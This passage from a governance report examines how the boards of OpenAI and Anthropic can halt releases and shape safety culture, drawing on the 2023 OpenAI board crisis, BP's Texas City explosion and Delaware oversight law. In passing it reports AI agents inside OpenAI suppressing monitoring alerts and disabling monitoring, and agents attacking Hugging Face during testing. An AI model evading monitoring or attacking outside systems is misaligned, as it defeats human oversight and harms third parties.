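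Then, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The committee could ask the teams to brief it before they publish, which would give it better independent advice than it is known to have had before. But the teams will leave when their projects end, and the committee needs help all year because it reviews every major release.

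Money could also bias the committee. The Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares in OpenAI Group if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed even when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. A tenfold rise in the share price by 2040 would require growth of about 17% a year and, if the company issued no new shares, would make it worth about $5 trillion.

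Delaying one model by a month would use one of the 180 months available to reach that target and hardly change the odds of reaching it. The warrant would matter more if the committee were considering a pause so long that OpenAI would lose its place among the leading developers. Even then, the Foundation's existing shares, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, give it a larger and more certain financial interest in growth than the warrant does. The committee members do not personally profit from the shares or the warrant.

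Personal holdings are a more direct concern. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, committee member Adam D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. A long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's need for chips. There is no evidence that his shares have influenced him, and he could step aside from a decision that affected Cerebras, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy on such conflicts.

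The meaning of "safety and security" could limit the committee more than any of these. The memorandum refers to processes for developing and deploying models, which clearly covers a launch but may not cover closing a safety team or dropping a tool that lets staff read a model's reasoning. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and suggested that OpenAI publish the relevant clauses to settle the question of scope.

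The scope of the power matters because a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them. The committee would have needed to review how staff tested models and to know that something was wrong.

### Who can block a release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, and the board and the LTBT receive the risk assessment only afterwards.

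The board and the trust each have a veto only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument about competitors' models described earlier. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of the five could block the decision even if every director supported it. A veto makes sense here because non-experts are fairly well placed to question an argument about what competitors are doing. But Anthropic's managers write the reasons, and if they conclude that the company's own safeguards are strong enough, they do not need anybody's approval.

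In every other case, directors who object would have to persuade Amodei, replace him or amend the framework. The trust can order an outside review, but the review would not in itself delay the release. Neither body has a quick way to stop a release, even if it is certain the release is a mistake.

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Directors could have cited that promise to justify delaying a release. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, in version 3 of the framework. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

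That argument has some force. A pause by Anthropic would not stop OpenAI, Google or the Chinese developers, and a promise that a company will break under pressure is not worth much. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. The change also matters especially for non-expert directors, because they can enforce a fixed rule without deciding how dangerous the model is. Without such a rule, they have to win an argument about risk against people who know more than they do.

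The decision contributed to a public protest on 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. Signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

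OpenAI's charter still contains a different kind of unilateral promise: to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the charter as the principles it will follow. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

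The other large American developers also leave releases to managers. The table follows Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | What a board or trust can block |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The SSC can halt any release |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the LTBT must each approve if "marginal risk" is a major reason for going ahead |
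| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies, which must find the safety case adequate | No specific veto; Alphabet's board has its general authority |
| Meta | A leadership team, which can demand more tests or safeguards | No specific veto; Meta's board has its general authority |
| xAI | Managers, with employees called "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers | No specific veto; SpaceX's board has its general authority |

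At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders control the votes and would prevail in any serious dispute. OpenAI has given a board committee the widest power to stop a release, but it is also the best-known case of a board failing to enforce its decision.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members when it announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023. Four of them had voted to dismiss him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; D'Angelo; Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his position as chair and resigned the same day.

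According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. The journalist Karen Hao, interviewed for Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, noted that after Altman returned they had still not specified their reasons, saying only that they had acted with OpenAI's mission in mind.

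The directors who dismissed Altman had evidence that they did not show. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, drawing on a long investigation in The New Yorker, reports that Sutskever had collected some seventy pages of internal messages about Altman and Brockman, but sent them to the other directors as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. In a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality," though Altman told the magazine that he did not recall saying so.

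Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. The board made Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

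More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Many signatories also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt an upcoming sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

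Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor became chair.

Two of the new directors then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of it in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

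### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the directors had no leverage. They could remove Altman as chief executive, but Microsoft supplied the computing power and much of the money, and the staff could take what they knew to another employer. The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If nearly everyone had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff. On this view, the decision would have failed however well the board had explained it.

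Financial self-interest does not fully explain why employees signed. Observer reports that the signatories included Lilian Weng, John Schulman and Matt Knight, who later led OpenAI's work on safety systems, alignment and security. Employees interested in these areas were among those most likely to listen to a board worried about the mission. They owned shares like everyone else, but the directors had also given them almost no reason to accept losing a popular chief executive and a successful company.

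The directors could have prepared better. Sutskever had had a year to consider the problem, and the board could have written a statement with two or three examples, checked that its interim chief executive would support the decision, and warned Microsoft shortly before the announcement. Toner said on a 2024 podcast that the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. That is a good reason not to tell Altman, and his campaign that weekend suggests their fear was justified. But it does not explain why they still had nothing more to tell the staff on Monday, when secrecy no longer protected them. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, as a company's lawyers would tend to advise.

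The decision may also have been wrong, and the staff may have corrected it. WilmerHale's finding that the conduct did not require removal gives this view some support. So does Sutskever's change of mind, although it came when the company seemed about to collapse and he may have been trying to save it. But he and Murati later testified under oath about what they considered Altman's dishonesty. Toner and McCauley wrote in May 2024 that Altman had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", as quoted in Observer. They saw the departure of Sutskever and other safety staff that month as a bad sign for OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance", according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024).

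Outsiders cannot settle whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but the board reversed its decision in November 2023 because the company was about to lose its staff. The lawyers did not report until March 2024, so the directors were not responding to an inquiry's findings. Even if the reversal was right, the same pressure could have forced a board to abandon a sound decision.

The board's weak leverage probably mattered most, and poor preparation weakened it much further. A fuller explanation might have kept a few hundred employees from signing, which would have weakened the threat and given the board time to negotiate. It might also have failed, since the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have been available. A lack of technical knowledge explains little of this, because the outcome depended on trust, money and jobs.

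In a dispute over a release, the SSC would be in a somewhat better position than the board was when it dismissed the chief executive in 2023. A delay doesn't remove anyone from their job, and it usually costs shareholders much less than losing a chief executive. The committee could also give more specific reasons, such as one missing test, and attorneys general could intervene if the company ignored a halt. But the directors' strongest internal remedy would still be to dismiss the managers who ignored it, and dismissal failed in 2023.

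The committee also keeps its proceedings confidential. If it had to defend an unpopular delay in public, it would start with no published reasons for its decision, as the 2023 board did. Before each major release, its members could list the evidence they expect to see. They could also agree with OpenAI in advance that they may publish the list if managers refuse to wait.

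## How directors and executives shape safety culture

A committee that can halt a launch rarely has to decide whether to do so. Between those decisions, engineers and managers make thousands of smaller ones, such as whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result. Directors influence these smaller decisions through the company's safety culture, which they shape mostly by choosing its executives.

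The psychologist Edgar Schein argued that leaders pass their beliefs on to an organisation mainly through what they pay attention to and measure, how they react in a crisis, how they allocate resources, how they themselves behave, and whom they reward, hire, promote or dismiss. He treated procedures, organisation charts and formal statements of philosophy as secondary, because they work only when they match what leaders do. A safety framework belongs in this secondary group, so a board that approves an excellent one but leaves everything else to the chief executive is relying on one of its weaker ways to shape culture.

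### From the director to the engineer

The board's choice of chief executive matters most, because staff copy the person at the top. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, testified in Musk v. Altman that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" at OpenAI in which others were "copying" his dishonesty. She was defending her own decision, but Schein would expect the behavior she described.

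Directors can judge the candour of a candidate for chief executive without technical training. They can ask former colleagues how quickly the candidate passed on bad news, and ask the candidate about a launch they delayed and what they lost by delaying it. But boards seldom get to choose a chief executive, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic are founders whom their boards would struggle to replace. A board can more easily influence appointments one level down, for example by interviewing the finalists for head of safety.

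Pay is also familiar to non-experts, since boards everywhere set it for senior executives. The difficulty at AI developers is the size of executives' shareholdings. If an executive owns $100 million of shares and a successful launch would raise the price by 2%, the launch is worth $2 million to them, so a $300,000 bonus for meeting safety targets is unlikely to change their mind about it. Requiring executives to hold their shares for several years would do more, because the price would have time to reflect any harm the model caused before they could sell. Boards should also avoid tying pay to a low number of incidents, because this rewards managers for not hearing about them.

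Budgets show staff what leaders care about. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its new Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that share. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote that his researchers were sometimes "struggling for compute". A director needs technical advice to judge whether 20% was the right amount, but can check whether the team received it by asking for one figure each quarter.

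Leaders also teach staff what matters by what they ask about. If a chief executive opens every meeting by asking about the launch date, staff will come prepared to discuss it. A chair can put safety first on the agenda and ask what the company stopped or postponed that quarter over safety concerns. If the answer is "nothing" for a whole year, the directors should ask why.

Finally, staff watch what happens to colleagues who bring bad news. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to shares and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped the provision. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research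 on the risks of advanced AI. He also said that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what the company considered fit to publish.

Any director could have asked to read the standard exit contract, and a lawyer on the board would have understood it at once. A board could also require managers to tell its safety committee before dismissing anyone in a safety role. Directors without technical expertise can check whether a person who raised a concern was promoted, sidelined or dismissed over the following year, though it may take an expert to decide whether the concern was justified.

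### Does leadership affect accidents?

Researchers have tested this mainly in factories, hospitals and other workplaces where injuries are frequent enough to measure. They usually measure safety climate, which is how much workers say, in a questionnaire, that their organisation values safety. This gives a rough picture of the culture at one moment.

*Workplace Safety* (2009), a meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley, Wallace and Burke, found that work groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure suggests that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups. For individual workers' perceptions of the climate, the correlation was only −0.14, or about 2% of the variation. This may be partly because luck plays a large part in whether any one worker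 has an accident, and some of that luck averages out across a group.

Sharon Clarke's *Safety Leadership* (2013), another meta-analysis, distinguished transformational leaders, who inspire people and invite their ideas, from active transactional leaders, who set clear expectations, watch for mistakes and correct them early. Transformational leadership was linked mainly to participation, such as volunteering for safety work, while active transactional leadership mattered more for following the rules. Clarke concluded that a combination probably works best. An AI developer needs both participation and rule-following, because staff have to finish the tests in the framework and also report anything unusual that the tests don't cover.

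The questionnaires have serious limits. The same worker often rates the boss, the climate and their own behaviour, so a contented worker may rate all three generously. Accidents also change people's answers. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. But they also found that workers' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of the climate.

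An experiment that the psychologist Dov Zohar published in 2002 gives better evidence that leaders cause some of the difference. Researchers regularly asked workers how often their supervisors had talked with them about safety, and gave the supervisors the results each week. The supervisors' managers saw the results too. Supervisors began to talk more about safety, minor injuries fell, and more workers wore earplugs. In the comparison groups, supervisors talked about safety no more than before.

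However, supervisors see their workers every day, while directors may never meet an engineer. The research shows that attention from a leader close to the work can reduce small, frequent injuries. A board would have to rely on several layers of managers to convey its attention to safety and, as BP's directors learned, that attention might not prevent rare disasters.

### What BP measured before Texas City exploded

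On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a government agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel, which BP did under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 on all five of BP's American refineries.

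The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which happen fairly often and usually hurt one person. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks. Failures of process safety are rare but can kill many people at once. BP tracked personal injuries closely, and its injury rates were improving. The panel found that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

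BP's pay had the same bias. According to the Chemical Safety Board, cost targets made up half of the bonus plan at Texas City and safety made up a tenth. The only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, so a manager could earn the whole safety bonus while the equipment decayed.

Baker's panel also criticised BP's leaders by name. John Browne, the chief executive, was well known for his leadership on climate change, and the panel thought the refineries would probably have been safer if he had shown comparable leadership on process safety. The panel found problems with the safety culture at all five refineries, but some refineries were much better than others. The same board oversaw them all, so local managers must also have made a considerable difference.

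BP's directors had been monitoring process safety using information that managers gave them. The panel said the safety systems worked much less well than the company believed, and that the board had not ensured that managers put an effective system in place. It asked the board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually to the directors on BP's progress. It also asked the board to publish its own reports, and wanted BP to track early signs of trouble as well as accidents.

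Two months later, the Chemical Safety Board went further, recommending that BP add a director with professional expertise in refineries and process safety. In November 2010, BP appointed Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had served on the panel with Baker. He had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, so he knew a great deal about preventing disasters, though his career had not been in oil. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had killed 11 people that April. Baker's panel had looked only at refineries, so the disaster isn't a fair test of its advice.

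An AI developer's directors could make BP's mistake if the figures they regularly see cover only common, visible failures, such as offensive answers or harmful requests that a model failed to refuse. A model can refuse 99% of requests for weapons recipes and still break out of a test environment, just as a refinery can have few falls and a badly maintained tower. For each catastrophe named in the safety framework, a director could ask which figure in the board's papers would get worse first. If nobody can name one, the board has no early warning of that catastrophe. Finding such figures is harder for AI developers than for refineries, because engineers have decades of experience with leaks and failed valves, while AI researchers are still working out which small failures come before large ones.

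### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI, or moved them under other managers. It has usually said that the work would continue elsewhere.

| Team | What happened | Where the work or people went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left | OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research |
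| AGI Readiness | Dissolved in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | Economists moved to the chief economist's team, some projects went to Mission Alignment, and other staff joined different teams |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded in February 2026, after 16 months | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left |
| Safety teams | Merged with research in the summer of 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, was leaving | They report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety |

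Some of AGI Readiness's projects therefore went to a team that OpenAI closed 16 months later. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that work continued.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the 2026 merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less power to delay a product, The Next Web reported. Both could be right, because a safety researcher who joins a project early can prevent problems that a final check would only detect, but may also find it awkward to object to a launch that their own manager wants. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the merger, so managers can still delay a model under the new arrangement.

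Many of the people who led this work have left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. People change jobs often in this industry, and competitors pay well for experienced researchers, but each departure removes someone who remembered earlier warnings and knew whom to contact.

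When managers propose to close a safety team, a non-expert board could ask them for a list of the team's projects, showing who will be responsible for each one and how much computing power it will have. The board could ask for the same list six months later to follow what has happened to the work.

### Why staff said they were leaving

The best-known complaint came from Leike, who said in May 2024 that safety had lost out to "shiny products." Fortune (2025) reports that he had also been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" before he resigned. Altman agreed at the time that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

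Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified as a witness for Elon Musk in May 2026 that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI after it dissolved her team, but she saw no opening to continue the work she cared about. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, The Mendocino Voice reported. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted OpenAI's argument for its Microsoft deals, that it needed a lot of computing power to develop commercial products, but said the mission did not necessarily require that computing power.

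On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He made an unusually useful comparison between them. At OpenAI, he said, many people had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

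In Schein's terms, Coxon was describing two basic assumptions that would need different remedies. Training and frank discussion might help people who have not thought hard about a danger, but would do little for people who already take it seriously and see it as their reason to hurry. Directors who share that belief will not notice that it is an assumption. Coxon complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure on it, but, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

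MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company replied immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said he thought the risk from present models was low. Within days, Dario Amodei set out a plan for developing AI more carefully, according to Syzov's *OpenAI safety employee resigns, claiming the company's culture is "broken"* (2026, in Ukrainian).

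Hubinger's reply is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a senior employee spoke publicly against the company's interests shortly before it listed its shares. That suggests employees have some freedom to speak, although it doesn't show that speaking changes any decision. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026, wrote when he left that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not explain exactly why he was leaving.

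David Robinson left OpenAI about a month after Coxon's resignation. He had helped draft its safety framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In his Atlantic essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he argued that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

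OpenAI had good reason to become optimistic. It released products, watched for problems and fixed them, and it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Schein thought basic assumptions form through repeated success of this kind. Releasing a model also reveals faults that no laboratory test would find. Robinson objects that trial and error guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

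He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, and to draw on safety expertise from other fields. This gives non-expert boards a more useful role than they might expect. A former head of airline safety might not understand how a model learns, but would recognize a company that takes rare disasters seriously. Of the directors OpenAI and Anthropic have named, Vas Narasimhan and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who both developed medicines, come closest to having this kind of background, though neither has run a nuclear plant or an airline.

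According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses are real, but they do not fully answer Robinson's criticism of a habit of finding problems late, because a company can pause each time it finds a problem and still be finding problems late.

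People who resign and write about it are not a fair sample of staff. Contented employees stay and say little, as do some worried ones who own valuable shares. Still, Robinson and Coxon knew different parts of the work, and both described companies moving faster than was safe.

### What the boards are known to have done

As far as the public record shows, executives made most of these decisions. Chen announced the 2026 merger in a memo to staff, and no public document shows that the SSC approved, questioned or discussed the closure of any safety team.

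The board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman probably affected the culture too, because staff saw that a chief executive could survive a conflict with the board. A later director would have to work hard to persuade staff that the board could protect anyone.

Anthropic's directors share responsibility for the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally, because its framework required the board to approve changes. They may have had good reasons, and Anthropic published its own at length. But employees would also have learned that the company may drop a safety promise when competitors do not make the same one, whether or not the directors intended that lesson.

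### Grading a culture from outside

Outsiders have tried to rate developers' safety cultures, mostly by reading what the companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for leaving a subject out to 100% for treating it in an exemplary way. Three criteria concern culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk ("tone from the top"), whether attention to risk is part of daily work (risk culture), and whether staff can report problems safely (speak-up culture).

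Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 50% for tone from the top, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Scores for risk culture were lower, with eight of the twelve companies at 10% or below. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. On speaking up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, partly for anonymous reporting. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework. The scores predate the version of Anthropic's framework that dropped the pause.

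Such scores say little about a developer's conduct, as xAI's case shows. xAI got its 50% for tone partly for a sentence saying that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also got 50% for risk culture, partly for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and 75% for its promises to whistleblowers. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation its framework had promised. They acknowledge that a developer would score well with a detailed document and badly with a thin one, whatever its actual habits.

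Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used broader evidence and judged xAI much more harshly. The institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. The experts gave xAI an F both overall and for governance and accountability, and the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. For governance, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, according to the institute's summary.

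The index comes closer to measuring culture when it compares a company's policy with what the company does. Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it and for suppressing dissent in other ways. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety and alignment researchers, and Robinson's essay. The reviewers also had to rely on leaks and on what companies had published or chosen to tell them.

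A board can get better evidence than any of these reviewers by asking the staff. It could hire an outside firm to run the same anonymous survey every six months, with questions such as "If I found a serious fault the day before a launch, would my manager delay it?" The directors could have the executives predict the results first. If the executives expect 90% of staff to say yes and only 55% do, the board learns that many staff doubt their managers and that the executives underestimated this doubt. The Baker Panel surveyed BP's refinery workers, which helped it see how much the sites differed. Surveys can still mislead, because employees with valuable shares may not want to record a problem shortly before a stock market listing, and people in a team of five may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

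Counts of reported incidents would also help, but directors could easily assume that fewer reports mean better safety. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, studied drug errors in hospital nursing units and found that the better-led units reported more of them, probably because nurses there felt safe enough to admit mistakes. Suppose two teams of the same size at an AI developer do similar work and each report one serious incident in a year, but one also reports 40 minor oddities and the other only two. The team with fewer reports is probably missing small problems or keeping quiet about them. A board could also ask who discovered each serious incident. If it was usually a customer, a journalist or the company that the model attacked, staff are either not seeing the warnings or not passing them on.

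## What the law requires of directors and who enforces it

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires their directors to make an honest attempt to learn about the company's most serious risks. Directors also must not knowingly ignore the warnings they receive. A careful board may go further by surveying its staff and counting small incidents, but a court is unlikely to order it to.

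### The duty of oversight

Delaware's judges developed this duty in lawsuits that shareholders brought on behalf of companies whose boards had failed to notice a disaster. The first concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest kind in corporate law to win.

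*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) describes the two routes to director liability that the Delaware Supreme Court set out in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders can show either that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring "red flags". Both routes require bad faith, so a board that tried but did the job badly will usually escape liability. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

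For many years shareholders almost always lost these cases. That began to change in 2019 with Marchand v. Barnhill, a case about the Texas ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 listeria bacteria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A lower court dismissed the shareholder's lawsuit because government inspectors visited Blue Bell's plants and the company had food-safety procedures.

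The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Managers ran the safety procedures, and the court examined what the board itself had done. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the minutes did not show that the directors heard about them. The court called food safety "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

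The Boeing ruling of September 2021 applied the same reasoning to a much more complicated product. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. None of the board's committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which dealt with risk, concentrated on finance. Managers mentioned safety to the board only occasionally, usually when it affected production or revenue. Boeing had no system for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors.

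The judge, Morgan Zurn, let the claim against the directors go ahead on both routes, because they had no system for monitoring safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem, putting off an investigation of their own. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Neither case went to trial, so the courts assumed the shareholders' account of the facts was true.

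Neither ruling depended on what the directors understood about bacteria or flight-control software. A director who doesn't know how listeria spreads can still ask for a monthly report on it. By the same reasoning, if the board of an AI developer never arranged to receive safety warnings, its directors could not defend themselves by saying that none of them understood the models, although that may explain why a director missed the meaning of a warning the board did receive.

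### How the duty applies to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have a board committee responsible for safety, which Boeing lacked, so a shareholder would find the first route difficult. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing corporate law to require such a committee at every AI start-up. The law would also need to specify who may sit on it. In May 2024, OpenAI would have met a requirement merely to have a safety committee, even though its CEO, Sam Altman, was helping to lead it.

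The second route depends on what directors knew. If nobody told the SSC about the agents' message board in May 2026, its members did not consciously ignore it. The law is therefore fairly lenient towards a board that never receives warnings, provided it made a real attempt to receive them. It may be harsher on the executives who failed to pass them on. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, which includes reporting red flags upwards.

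OpenAI's directors are in a weaker legal position than they were before the Hugging Face attack. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bafus and colleagues argue that directors who rely on AI to watch for risks don't need a deep technical understanding of the algorithm, but must know what the system is for, which risks it covers and how to evaluate it. They also may not ignore evidence that it is failing to raise alarms. A director who heard OpenAI's October finding and did not ask what managers were doing about it would have trouble claiming ignorance later.

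Most successful oversight claims involve a company that broke the law, and courts have been reluctant to allow them over ordinary business risks. Shareholders sued Marriott's directors after hackers stole data about hundreds of millions of hotel guests. In 2021 the court wrote that cybersecurity increasingly called for board oversight, as Bafus and colleagues point out, but it dismissed the case because the directors had received regular reports. A year later another judge dismissed a similar case against the directors of the software company SolarWinds, who had allegedly gone two years without discussing cybersecurity. He thought their oversight was poor but found that the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or linked the attack to a breach of law by the company. Because successful claims usually involve lawbreaking, AI safety statutes could expose directors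 to more lawsuits even if the statutes never mention boards.

These lawsuits also compensate the company, not the people it harmed. If a model helped someone kill a thousand people but the developer lost little money, its shareholders would have little to claim.

### Relying on experts

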